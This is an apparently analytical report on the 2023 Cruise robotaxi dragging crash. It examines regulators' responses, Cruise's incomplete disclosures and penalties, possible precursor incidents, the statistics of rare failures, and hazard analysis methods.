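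However, NHTSA had figures only for the braking problem. Its opening notice (NHTSA, 2022) counted the three braking crashes but left stalls out of its table. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that one of the uncounted stalls had blocked a fire truck on its way to a fire.

The inquiry was also slow. It took 20 months, though it was only a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a NHTSA investigation. NHTSA closed it in August 2024, citing Cruise's recall and data from Cruise that showed less hard braking after software updates, Sriram reported for Reuters. By then Cruise had stopped running driverless cars in San Francisco, and the inquiry had neither restricted nor cleared them while they were running.

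### The vote of 10 August

The CPUC approved Cruise's request by three votes to one. The commissioner who voted against it and at least one who voted for it agreed that important data was missing.

John Reynolds said in the CPUC (2023) announcement that the agency did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. But he believed the technology could make roads safer, and expected companies and emergency crews to work out problems together as they arose. Genevieve Shiroma said at the approval meeting that the CPUC lacked the information to evaluate safety comprehensively, especially how the cars affected emergency crews. San Francisco (2023) quoted this statement in its motion to suspend the approval, and reported that she thought it short-sighted to expand the service before dealing with the incidents on the street.

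The CPUC's rules supported Reynolds's position. Under a 2020 decision, a company could meet the licensing requirements without showing how often its cars blocked a fire engine. San Francisco replied that state law made the CPUC responsible for the safety of the public as well as passengers. The city argued that the DMV's approval set an upper limit on where and when Cruise could drive, and that the CPUC could allow less.

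The city had the stronger argument, at least on whether the CPUC should have attached conditions. The CPUC had just written that minor incidents could be important leading indicators, but it did not make the expansion conditional on Cruise reducing them.

Cruise relied mainly on outcomes, arguing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. The CPUC accepted that no reported incident had caused bodily harm. Even if both claims were accurate, neither addressed the city's complaint, because a car that blocks a fire station usually injures nobody and doesn't count as a collision.

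San Francisco also cited Philip Koopman, who had told a legislative hearing in July that it was far too early to say whether driverless cars killed fewer people. Human drivers go about 100 million miles between deaths, and the companies had driven between one and three million. This is a good answer to broad claims about saving lives but a weaker one to Cruise's collision statistics, since collisions are much more common than deaths and take fewer miles to measure.

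### The city's argument about scale

San Francisco filed its motion on 16 August, six days after the vote. It argued mainly that unresolved faults would cause more trouble as the fleet grew. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had told investors on 25 July that the city could absorb at least several thousand Cruise cars. Cruise then had 390, and Vogt expected to have several times as many within six months. The city expected incidents to increase at least in proportion to the fleet, and stalls to do more damage downtown at rush hour than they had late at night.

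Cruise could point to its falling stall rate, which by its own figures was about 2.6 times lower in June than its average for the year so far. But at June's rate, a fleet more than 2.6 times as large, with each car driving as far as before, would have produced more stalls than the city had been complaining about.

The same arithmetic applies to rarer and more serious faults. Cruise later estimated that a collision like the dragging would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the pace of early 2023, its San Francisco cars would have taken roughly 2.6 to 26 years to drive that far. A fleet ten times as large, with each car driving just as much, would have taken roughly three months to 2.6 years. Nobody had this estimate in August, but it shows why a fault that seems negligible in a small fleet can matter a great deal once the fleet grows.

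The city also argued that the CPUC had broken California's environmental law by approving the expansion without first studying its effects, which under that law include effects on emergency access. The city thought the CPUC was letting the project go ahead to find out what harm it would do.

Suspending the approval would have had a limited effect. San Francisco itself told the CPUC that a stay would not remove any Cruise cars already carrying paying passengers, or stop Cruise from testing. Cruise could also already offer free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, so one of its cars could have been at the crash site, 5th and Market Streets, at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October without the new approval. A stay might have made the crash less likely by slowing the fleet's growth, but it would not have changed how a car responded to a collision.

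### Half the fleet

The DMV acted much faster than the other two agencies. On 18 August, the day after a fire truck hit a Cruise car, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated what it called "recent concerning incidents". TTNews' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* reported that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The limit was to last until the investigation ended and Cruise had taken corrective action. Eight days earlier, the CPUC had approved the expansion with no limit on the number of cars.

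A smaller fleet was a reasonable precaution because it reduced the public's exposure to every fault, including undiscovered ones, but it did not make any individual car safer. Cruise responded by citing its mileage and how often its cars had encountered emergency vehicles, much as it had when addressing the CPUC.

The DMV doesn't seem to have expected the reduction to last long. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise released in January 2024, the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the company's San Francisco operations. The dragging happened the day before. Gordon offered to reschedule, but Cruise kept the appointment and added a briefing on the crash.

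### One fault at a time

Cruise tended to treat each serious failure as specific to one scenario. It called the June 2022 left-turn collision a "singular, exceptional event" and described the March 2023 bus collision as a problem with articulated vehicles. Its recall after the October 2023 dragging covered collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

Companies have good reasons to make narrow repairs. Engineers can test a narrow fix against the failure that prompted it and install it quickly, as Cruise did when it fixed the bus fault in two days. Broad changes to driving software can introduce new faults, and the bus fault itself had arrived with a routine software release. A recall filing also has to identify a defect and a remedy, which encourages a company to describe the problem narrowly.

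But a company can make a narrow repair without believing that the problem is equally narrow. Cruise handled the left-turn collision better than it described it. It suspended such turns across the fleet, treating one crash as a reason to doubt all of them until it knew more.

At a leadership meeting on the afternoon of 3 October 2023, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected pedestrians, including anyone underneath them. Quinn Emanuel found that Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided a shutdown wasn't justified given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning a situation so unusual that engineers would hardly expect it. Cruise could have disabled the post-collision pull-over without grounding the fleet, but it isn't clear whether anyone proposed that.

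This reasoning made it hard for any single crash to change Cruise's mind. If a good overall record outweighs each unusual failure, and each failure counts as unusual because its details are new, the company can keep having serious failures without concluding that something broader is wrong. Koopman objects that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. A particular freak accident may be very unlikely, but so many are possible that a large fleet will eventually encounter some.

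Cruise also overstated its safety record. In a blog post on 24 October, it said the dragging was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles, and Quinn Emanuel repeated this without comment. But the pedestrian a Cruise car hit on 26 August had gone to hospital with knee pain, and that crash had helped prompt the inquiry NHTSA opened eight days before the blog post. Cruise may not have counted knee pain as an injury, in which case it should have said so.

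Cruise's narrow fixes were mostly sound repairs, but it relied on them too heavily as a way of learning from failures. The stalls and blocked fire crews raised the more general question of whether the cars were ready to drive without anyone inside. Koopman considers the many incidents with emergency crews "ample warnings" that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. He wrote this after the crash, when it was easier to see, but the anonymous letter of May 2022 had already claimed that Cruise launched its service too soon, and San Francisco had been making a similar case for months. Acting on that warning would not have required finding the faulty collision software, because a safety driver could have stopped the car whatever the cause.

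### What Cruise told people about the dragging

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise briefed NHTSA, the DMV and several city agencies that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions, but not to point out the dragging themselves.

In the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, the video kept freezing or blacking out because of a poor internet connection. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although the car's second movement was listed as the "biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. NHTSA received the video a few hours later, but the DMV did not receive a copy for ten days. DMV staff later said that the footage Cruise played for them ended at the car's first stop. Cruise's employees mostly remembered showing the full video, and Quinn Emanuel thought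 they probably had, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

San Francisco's transport, fire and police officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise confirmed that it had. The city's officials were the only ones to discuss the dragging with Cruise that day, although Cruise trusted them least. One of its senior executives had earlier written that a city transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us".

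Cruise gave reporters a worse account. It showed them a video that ended before its car hit the pedestrian, and told them that the car had come to a complete stop right after the impact. It kept doing this for hours after its leaders knew the statement was wrong. They reasonably wanted to correct early news reports that had left out the Nissan, but they put this ahead of telling the whole story.

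Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the second movement, although federal rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there was nothing new to add. A paralegal prepared both reports, though a senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve the first. Cruise included the movement in its 30-day report on 3 November, after GM pressed for it.

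### What the review found, and what it left out

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

Cruise's preparations for a 13 October call with NHTSA about the coming pedestrian inquiry show this attitude. Staff planned to question NHTSA's motives and call such inquiries "punitive". One employee told senior colleagues that the pressure for the inquiry was no doubt coming from safety advocates and trial lawyers. A company that sees an investigation mainly as an attack is less likely to ask whether the investigators have noticed something useful.

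This is not a finding about Cruise's safety culture. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's operations to engineers, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its analysis, so neither examined how Cruise decided which incidents were serious or whether it looked for links between them. Quinn Emanuel did say the poor response reflected weaknesses that existed before the crash, but its examples came from the handling of the crash itself.

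Quinn Emanuel's account is also limited because the firm did not interview the regulators, so it reconstructed the disputed meetings mainly from Cruise's side. Smith's *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) points out that the firm represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

Luu, who published a summary of the report, thinks the behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. He sees a clash between the cultures of technology companies and safety-critical industries. That may well explain how Cruise's staff behaved, but it doesn't excuse them, because Cruise was running cars on public streets under rules that explicitly required it to report what happened after a crash.

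### The suspension and the penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it was concerned that the cars could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians and because, it said, Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. The DMV had learned about that movement from another agency. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. On 27 October, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere.

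Eleven employees with some involvement in the briefings left the company, which later cut its workforce by 24 percent. Vogt resigned. Three agencies then penalised Cruise over what it had told them, or failed to tell them, about the crash:

| Agency | Penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Cruise's first settlement offer was $75,000, with better reporting of collisions and minimal risk stops |
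| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Not given |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | $500,000 | A safety compliance programme and annual reports under a three-year agreement |

TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) gives the first two figures. The third is part of a deferred prosecution agreement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes. Under the agreement, prosecutors can take the charge to court if Cruise breaks the terms.

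In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The firm's conclusion therefore deserves less weight now than when it came out. Cruise's admission does not strictly contradict it, since Quinn Emanuel was describing the evidence it had reviewed by January and Cruise later settled a criminal case. Cruise had also sent NHTSA the full video on the same day as the false report, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide the dragging.

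### Whether earlier reports had the same gap

None of the penalties concerned an earlier crash, and the admission covers only the October reports, so they do not show that Cruise falsified anything about its previous collisions. According to a Cruise employee, a NHTSA official acknowledged in October that the company willingly gave the agency whatever it asked for.

The review does, however, give some reason to read Cruise's earlier crash reports carefully. Some Cruise staff believed that a report to NHTSA only had to describe the collision, not what the car did next. After the suspension, a Cruise lawyer drafted an explanation for employees that said the one-day report had followed the company's "usual practice" by notifying NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise let a paralegal decide whether a crash needed reporting.

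If that was the usual practice, earlier reports may have left out how the cars moved after a collision, which an investigator would need to know to find a precursor to the dragging. The practice may not have been universal, since the employee who had set up the reporting system, who was on holiday at the time of the crash, thought the report on it should have included the second movement.

State records are unlikely to fill the gap. Cruise concluded that it did not have to file the DMV's written collision report even for the dragging, because the car was driving under a deployment permit. The state's standard accident form, which Cruise did file, covered only insurance.

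## Did any earlier incident share a cause with the dragging?

The answer depends on what counts as a shared cause. In the strictest sense, an earlier incident would have come from the same software fault, which made the Collision Detection Subsystem misclassify a frontal impact as a side impact. More loosely, it might have exposed the same weakness, such as failing to keep track of something the sensors could no longer detect, even if different code was responsible. More loosely still, it might have reflected the same habit at Cruise, such as treating awkward scenarios as too unlikely to plan for.

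An earlier incident's value as a warning depends heavily on what it shared with the dragging. If they shared a fault, engineers could have learned what to fix. If they shared only a weakness, engineers could have learned where to look for faults, and if they shared only a habit, just that someone needed to look.

### What the cars did after earlier collisions

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many collisions, so some earlier collisions almost certainly ended that way. A correct pull-over and a mistaken one could look identical to a bystander. They differed in where the software had located the impact, which only Cruise's own data could show.

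There is no publicly known earlier case of a Cruise car driving with a person underneath it, or of the subsystem identifying the wrong side of the car as the point of impact. NHTSA mentioned neither when it closed its pedestrian inquiry. This is fairly good evidence against an earlier dragging, because the agency had analysed 2,759 reports and would have had good reason to mention one. It is much weaker evidence against harmless errors in locating an impact, because the closing summary is only two pages long and gives few details of individual crashes.

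Cruise's search of its past driving data could have found other collisions that the subsystem had located incorrectly. In its recall report, the company called the dragging a "singular incident" but did not say whether the search had found any.

Even if the fault had been there from the start, it would probably not have caused an earlier dragging. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At Cruise's estimated rate of one dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles, the expected number over that distance is between 0.05 and 0.5. The lack of a known earlier case is therefore weak evidence that the fault was new.

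Milder versions of the error may have been more common, and crash reports are the obvious place to look for them. In *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency*, Koopman (2023) compared NHTSA's crash database with California's for July and August 2023. He found 39 crashes of Cruise cars without safety drivers in the federal database, but only eight of those in the state's. Seven of the 31 missing crashes had caused or might have caused an injury. He acknowledged that Cruise might not have been legally required to report those crashes to the state.

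Cruise's own report to NHTSA is probably the fullest public account of most of these crashes, but Cruise withheld street names and could withhold other details as confidential. Koopman was checking whether the reports existed, not what the cars did after contact.

Those accounts may leave out later movement, as Cruise's federal report on the dragging did. In October 2023 Koopman supposed that a redacted passage in that report hid the second movement, but Quinn Emanuel later showed that Cruise had never included it. If an earlier report mentions a pull-over, that is good evidence that one happened, but the lack of a mention is almost no evidence that the car stayed where it was.

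Two of the crashes in Koopman's comparison involved people outside vehicles. In one, on 26 August, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph. The subsystem probably had to choose a response to that collision, five weeks before it chose the wrong one in the October dragging. Published accounts don't cover what the car did after the impact. If it pulled over, Cruise had a warning that its cars might drive off after hitting someone, but if it stayed where it was, the design worked in an ordinary case.

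In the other crash, a Cruise car made contact with a cyclist while reversing, causing a minor injury. Koopman summarizes the crash in one line and doesn't explain why the car was reversing or whether its software had located the cyclist correctly. This may be the earlier crash most worth investigating, because the car may have lost track of the cyclist at close range. That is only an inference, and the cyclist could equally have ridden into the car's path.

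The best-documented earlier case of a Cruise car moving after contact occurred on 31 May 2023, when a fire officer pushed the side of a car. The car reported a collision and then moved closer to a fire engine. The contact was on the side, so the subsystem may have classified it correctly. But the incident suggests that Cruise let its cars drive off after contact with a person at the side, and on 2 October the software probably applied the same rule to a person it had wrongly located at the side.

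No investigator has connected the two events, and the comparison fails if remote staff told the car to move on 31 May. If the comparison holds, the officer's push was a precursor to one part of the October failure. There may have been other such precursors, because the officer was following fire department instructions that other crews may also have used.

Exponent reviewed the 19 work orders for the car that dragged the pedestrian, dated 20 June to 2 October 2023, and found no persistent problem relevant to the crash. The last was from the morning of the crash, when the car's right front camera needed recalibrating. Staff cleaned the sensors, ran calibration tests and finished shortly before noon. However, the subsystem used lidar to locate nearby objects, and Exponent found no sensor failure that could have contributed to the crash.

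### Comparing the incidents link by link

The table compares the main earlier incidents with the five failures in the October crash. "Yes" means an incident involved the same kind of failure, "no" means its known details suggest it didn't, and "unknown" means there isn't enough public information to tell. No investigator has published such a comparison, so every mark is an inference from the evidence in the last column.

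| Earlier incident | Seeing the danger | Tracking the person or object | Classifying the collision | Moving again | Consulting staff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-turn crash, June 2022 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The software tracked the other car but wrongly predicted that it would turn into the Cruise car's path |
| Bus crash, March 2023 | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The software misjudged the hidden front section of the bus |
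| Fire truck crash, August 2023 | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cruise said the car identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view, but gave no timing for the siren |
| Rear-end crashes after hard braking | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cruise listed a loss of sensor precision at close range as a possible cause |
| Pedestrian crash, 26 August 2023 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The pedestrian stepped into the car's own path, and the published accounts end at the impact |
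| Cyclist crash, July or August 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The public summary mentions only a reversing car and a minor injury |
| Stalls and clusters | No | No | No | No | No | The cars stayed still, and some were waiting for staff |
| Fire hoses, 2022 and 2023 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One car stopped in front of hoses and then drove over them, for reasons nobody has published |
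| Overhead wires, March 2023 | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Two cars caught a wire and kept going, and a fire officer inferred that they had not recognised the contact |
| Push by a fire officer, May 2023 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | The car reported a collision and then moved |
| Near miss with a firefighter, July 2023 | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Unknown | The car passed a truck that was about to reverse and never slowed down, but touched nobody |

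Only the incident with the wires matches as many as two links. The bigger problem is that eight of the eleven marks are "unknown" in the column for classifying the collision, the step that was the root cause of the dragging.

No known earlier incident clearly involved a Cruise car asking staff for help and then making a risky move before anyone could answer. The usual complaint was that the cars sat in the road and waited.

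### The case for a shared weakness

In both the bus crash and the 2 October crash, the car had good evidence of what was in front of it, but part of its software relied on a poor estimate of something the sensors could barely detect or could not detect at all. In the bus crash, the software relied on a prediction about the bus's hidden front section even though the rear section was slowing down ahead. On 2 October, one part of the software braked for something in front, and the Collision Detection Subsystem then registered a side impact.

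This comparison is also an inference, but it is specific enough to have been useful. After the bus crash, an engineer could have asked where else the software let a prediction or an unreliable track override what the sensors detected, and one answer would have been how the subsystem located an impact. A review might well have missed it, because the bus fault was in how the car predicted other traffic, while the subsystem chose a response only after a collision. The bus fault was also much newer, and fixing it could not have fixed the subsystem.

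The March 2023 incident on Clay Street, in which Cruise cars caught a wire, suggests a different weakness. The cars apparently did not treat resistance as a sign that something was caught, and neither did the car on 2 October. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, that car's system had flagged a failed wheel speed sensor, which means it treated the effect of a trapped person as a fault in the car.

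If Cruise had investigated how its cars could pull a wire along a street, it might have added a check for unexplained resistance. Such a check might have shortened the dragging, because on 2 October the traction control reacted to the pedestrian's body two seconds before a mismatch in wheel speeds triggered the stop. It could not have prevented the dragging, because the car had to be moving before it met any resistance.

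The hoses are weaker evidence of a shared cause than they first appear, because the car that drove over hoses in June 2022 had stopped in front of them first and so had probably detected them. Wrongly treating a hose as safe to cross is a different error from losing track of a person at the bumper, even though Cruise's recall concerned pedestrians who, like hoses, were low on the ground.

Earlier mistakes by remote staff are also weak evidence of a shared cause. The best-documented ones involved stopping cars too readily, whereas on 2 October the car moved before staff could make any decision.

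### The case against

Most of the complaints about Cruise concerned cars that would not move, but the dragging happened because a car moved after a collision. The stalls alone would have suggested making Cruise cars get out of the way more readily, which would have made the dragging more likely if applied to collisions.

The stalls and the dragging have one real connection, but it counts against treating them as the same problem. On 16 October Cruise told the DMV that the car had begun two minimal risk manoeuvres. The collision triggered the first, a pull-over. In the second, the car detected what it treated as a fault in itself, stopped in the road and stayed there with the pedestrian underneath. This was in effect a stall, though no investigator calls it one, and it ended the dragging after 20 feet, when the pull-over could have continued for up to 100.

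One could argue that the stalls and the pull-over came from the same weakness, because in both cases a Cruise car carried out a standard manoeuvre without establishing that it was safe in that situation. It was dangerous to stop in front of a fire engine or to pull over with someone under the car.

That is a fair criticism of the design, and Cruise already had plenty of evidence for it from the times its cars blocked fire crews. But it is too general to have warned of the dragging, because it would apply to almost any badly chosen stop and would not have led anyone to examine how the subsystem located an impact.

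A safety driver could probably have prevented both the dragging and many of the stalls, as Koopman argues, but this does not show that they had the same cause. Someone in the car could deal with a jammed door, a lost server connection and a misjudged collision, even though these problems have nothing else in common.

### Habits at Cruise

Cruise's habit of treating each failure as a special case could have contributed to the dragging only if it also influenced which scenarios Cruise chose to design for before the crash. Koopman says it is not known whether Cruise had identified the risk of moving after a misjudged impact and accepted it, or had never tracked it. If Cruise had already listed the risk, it didn't need an earlier incident as a warning. Otherwise, an incident such as the officer's push might have been its best chance to notice the risk.

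Luu transcribed Slack messages in which Cruise's leaders discussed the crash. At 6:25 the next morning Gil West, the chief operating officer, told six senior colleagues that the car had moved before remote assistance connected. He described a "low collision and looking for pull over before e-stop hit", a terse but fairly accurate account of what had gone wrong. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, and thought the result "might be quite powerful".

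Vogt was apparently thinking about how to defend the company, which is understandable nine hours after a crash for which early news reports had wrongly blamed Cruise alone. Later that day, his engineers did ask whether to ground the fleet. But neither message includes a question about whether the software had misjudged other collisions.

Cruise also had trouble getting information from the street to the people who could act on it. On the night of the crash, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood what had happened until the next morning. The company does not appear to have interviewed its remote assistance staff about the crash until 10 October.

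Something similar may have happened after the Clay Street incident. Cruise employees went to the scene, but the incident seems to be missing from the company's later count of retrievals. This comparison is an inference from two incomplete records. If it is right, Cruise may have overlooked precursors that its staff had seen, but poor communication would not explain why the software made the car drive off.

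### Did complaints about blocked streets encourage the pull-over?

The stalls could have contributed to the dragging, even though they didn't resemble it, if complaints about them led Cruise to make its cars clear the road sooner. Koopman offers this only as a possibility. In his longer paper, he cites the August 2023 jam in North Beach as an example of the publicity about the stalls.

Cruise said in its recall report that the car's manoeuvre after a collision was meant to minimise safety risks "and other disruption". This shows that Cruise wanted to avoid blocking streets, but not that complaints were the reason. Engineers can work out without complaints that a stopped car holds up traffic, and human drivers commonly pull over after a minor bump for the same reason.

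California's rules don't seem to explain the design either. The state's definition of a minimal risk condition, as quoted by Quinn Emanuel, covers a failure of the driving system or of a human driver who should have taken over, but it doesn't mention collisions. So Cruise itself seems to have chosen to use the same kind of manoeuvre after a crash.

Given the dates, complaints are unlikely to have been the original reason for the pull-over. The earliest recalled software dates from 26 October 2021. The fire department first reported a Cruise car in April 2022, and San Francisco's count of unplanned stops begins at the end of May 2022. Smart Cities Dive dates the complaints about stranded vehicles from the start of service in summer 2022, presumably meaning paid rides. The North Beach jam came more than 21 months after the first recalled software.

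Complaints could still have influenced later versions of the software. The recall covered two years of software, and in that time Cruise could have allowed cars to pull over after a wider range of collisions or changed how the subsystem estimated a collision's severity. By August 2023 Cruise had reason to avoid making cars wait for remote staff, because one car in North Beach had waited and about ten had ended up blocking the street. But there is no public record of such a change, and most of the complaints were about cars that had stopped without hitting anything.

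Cruise's internal documents may show whether the complaints influenced its rules on where a car could pull over. Exponent reviewed the company's reasons for those rules, but the passage that follows is blacked out in the public version. Cruise also used its software release records to count the recalled units, and those records might show whether it loosened the rules after the complaints began. Without that evidence, the complaints remain a possible influence on the later design but a poor explanation for why the pull-over existed at all.

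## Could counting minor incidents have predicted this crash?

No earlier case of the fault is publicly known, but Cruise's cars may not have driven far enough to produce one. They had covered just over 3 million miles when Cruise addressed the CPUC's hearing in August 2023. Cruise later estimated one dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the cars would probably have driven 3 million miles without dragging anyone, even with the fault.

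### How much a clean record could prove

The usual tool for this is a Poisson model, which treats rare events as independent and equally likely in every mile. If a fault causes one accident every r miles on average, a fleet that drives m miles can expect m/r accidents. The chance of having none is e^(−m/r), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m/r).

In 3 million miles, the expected number of accidents is 0.03 at the low end of Cruise's range and 0.3 at the high end, so the chance of at least one is 3 percent or 26 percent. By the time of the crash, Cruise put its total at more than 5 million miles, which raises the chances to 5 percent and 39 percent.

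An engineer can also use the model to work out which accident rates a clean record rules out. If a fleet would be expected to have three accidents over a given distance, the chance that it has none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So after m miles without an accident, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/m accidents per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

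For 3 million clean miles, the rule excludes only rates above one per million miles. Even the high end of Cruise's estimate is a tenth of that. The table extends both calculations at the early 2023 pace of Cruise's San Francisco cars, about 10,500 miles a day.

| Miles driven | Time at that pace | Chance of at least one accident, at one per 100 million miles | Chance at one per 10 million miles | A clean record rules out rates above |
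|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 months | 1% | 10% | 1 per 330,000 miles |
| 3 million | 9 months | 3% | 26% | 1 per million |
| 5 million | 16 months | 5% | 39% | 1 per 1.7 million |
| 10 million | 2.6 years | 10% | 63% | 1 per 3.3 million |
| 30 million | 7.8 years | 26% | 95% | 1 per 10 million |
| 100 million | 26 years | 63% | over 99.9% | 1 per 33 million |

Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million miles without an accident caused by the fault to show, by driving alone, that it caused fewer than one per 10 million miles. A larger fleet would have covered that distance sooner, but people on the street would still have been exposed to the risk for all 30 million miles before anyone knew the result.

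The model crudely assumes a constant rate, which can't be right, because Cruise kept changing its software and was moving from quiet night-time streets to busier ones. But the resulting errors are probably small compared with the tenfold width of Cruise's range.

### Why miles are the wrong unit

The fault could appear only when a person was low on the ground in the car's path. Miles driven on empty streets at night tested the car's steering and braking, but not how the Collision Detection Subsystem located an impact with someone lying at the bumper.

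The rate of draggings per mile is the product of three quantities: how often a car hits a person on the ground, how often the subsystem then mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact, and how often the car then drives off with the person underneath. Suppose, for illustration, that a car hits someone on the ground once every 5 million miles, that the subsystem makes this mistake half the time, and that every such mistake leads to a dragging. There would then be one dragging every 10 million miles, which is the high end of Cruise's estimate. A subsystem that failed half the time would therefore look excellent when measured per mile, because it would rarely be needed.

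In Cruise's first million driverless miles, the only reported contacts with vulnerable road users involved stationary Cruise cars. No reported case resembled the 2 October crash, in which a moving Cruise car hit a pedestrian, so those miles give no evidence of how the cars would respond in that situation.

There were a few related trials later, in the pedestrian collisions before the dragging, of which there were at most four. Nobody outside Cruise knows whether the subsystem located those correctly. Even four successes out of four would not have ruled out that it was wrong more than half the time. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but by exact calculation, a subsystem that got 53 percent of such collisions wrong would still have a 5 percent chance of getting four in a row right. And if those pedestrians were upright, they were easier for the sensors to see than a woman lying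 face down.

The subsystem had to locate impacts with other vehicles far more often, but these were easier to locate. A car is large, so the lidar is unlikely to lose track of it at close range the way it lost track of the pedestrian. If Cruise had checked how well the subsystem located impacts with cars, the results might well have been good, which would have given the company unwarranted confidence.

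### Where minor incidents do help

Counting minor incidents works well for predicting serious ones when the two differ only by luck. In hard braking, for example, the car does the same thing each time, and whether anyone gets hurt depends largely on who is close behind. NHTSA's figures give about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events and one collision for every 220 pedestrian conflicts, though both ratios are rough because NHTSA defined the minor events broadly.

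Changes show up sooner in the larger counts. The five pedestrian collisions that NHTSA counted are consistent with an underlying average anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7, so they were too few to show whether a software update had halved the risk. Conflicts averaged about 38 a month over the 29 months that NHTSA's inquiry covered. If that rate halved, the drop would probably be clear within a month or two.

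This is a strong argument for the near-miss reporting that San Francisco wanted. But it depends on the ratio of conflicts to collisions staying roughly the same. An update that made cars give pedestrians more room could sharply reduce conflicts without reducing the rare cases in which the software loses track of someone.

The dragging belonged to neither series. When a Cruise car passed too close to a pedestrian, or braked sharply in front of a cyclist who didn't hit it, the car had no collision to respond to, so these incidents could not reveal a mistake in how the subsystem chose a response. The stalls were even less informative. At one retrieval every 11,500 miles, Cruise could expect between 870 and 8,700 retrievals for each dangerous collision of this kind, and the stalls would not have indicated whether such a collision was coming soon.

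Cruise could have used the pedestrian counts to make a more limited prediction. Conflicts were so frequent, and the fleet was growing, that a moving Cruise car would almost certainly hit somebody eventually. That was a good reason to check in advance what a car would do after hitting someone.

The same fault may also have caused minor incidents. The subsystem grouped small objects with people, and a fallen traffic cone or a bag of rubbish could presumably have disappeared from the lidar's view at the bumper much as the pedestrian did. A Cruise car could then have hit the object, registered a side impact and pulled over with the object underneath, causing at worst a scraped bumper.

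Cruise could have searched for such errors by comparing where the subsystem placed each impact with what the cameras had recorded. At the collision rate of their first million driverless miles, its cars would have had about 180 collisions in 5 million miles. If the subsystem had misplaced only 2 percent of them, the chance of at least one error in the record would have been 97 percent. A count of misplaced impacts, including harmless ones, might therefore have given warning. But the error may have occurred only with low objects, in which case the 180 collisions would have offered far fewer chances to see it.

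### Finding the fault without waiting for an accident

In hazard analysis, an engineer writes down an outcome that must not happen, such as a car driving off with a person underneath it, and works back through everything that could lead to it. Koopman argues that developers should use this method to track rare, high-consequence situations and resolve them before they can happen on public roads.

This approach does not require engineers to foresee an exact sequence of events, which Cruise's staff thought unreasonable to expect in this case. An engineer could have asked what the car should do with a person underneath it without imagining the Nissan's role, because a person can end up in front of a car in many other ways. Koopman points out that this pedestrian might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's path. Someone could also trip or fall off a bicycle.

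The methods were available before the crash. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) analyses a generic fleet of cars that drive themselves within set conditions while remote staff oversee them. The team did the work at UCLA between July 2022 and June 2023, but the report came out after the crash.

They combined four techniques. Event sequence diagrams trace a situation's possible outcomes, and fault trees trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Concurrent task analysis maps what people and machines have to do at the same time. System-theoretic process analysis looks for dangerous interactions between parts, even when every part works as designed, so it suits this crash well.

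Ma and colleagues identified 20 hazard scenarios this way, arising from system failures, human errors and unsafe interactions. They rated risk on qualitative scales for severity, controllability and frequency, so they didn't need millions of miles of data. They had concluded from real fleets' incident reports that operations needed more attention, but they could list each hazard without waiting for it to cause an accident.

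Their study doesn't prove that Cruise would have found this fault, because they described hazards at the level of whole subsystems. Finding the fault would have required examining how one subsystem looked up the position of an object it could barely detect. But an analyst wouldn't have needed that detail to ask whether a car should move after hitting a person.

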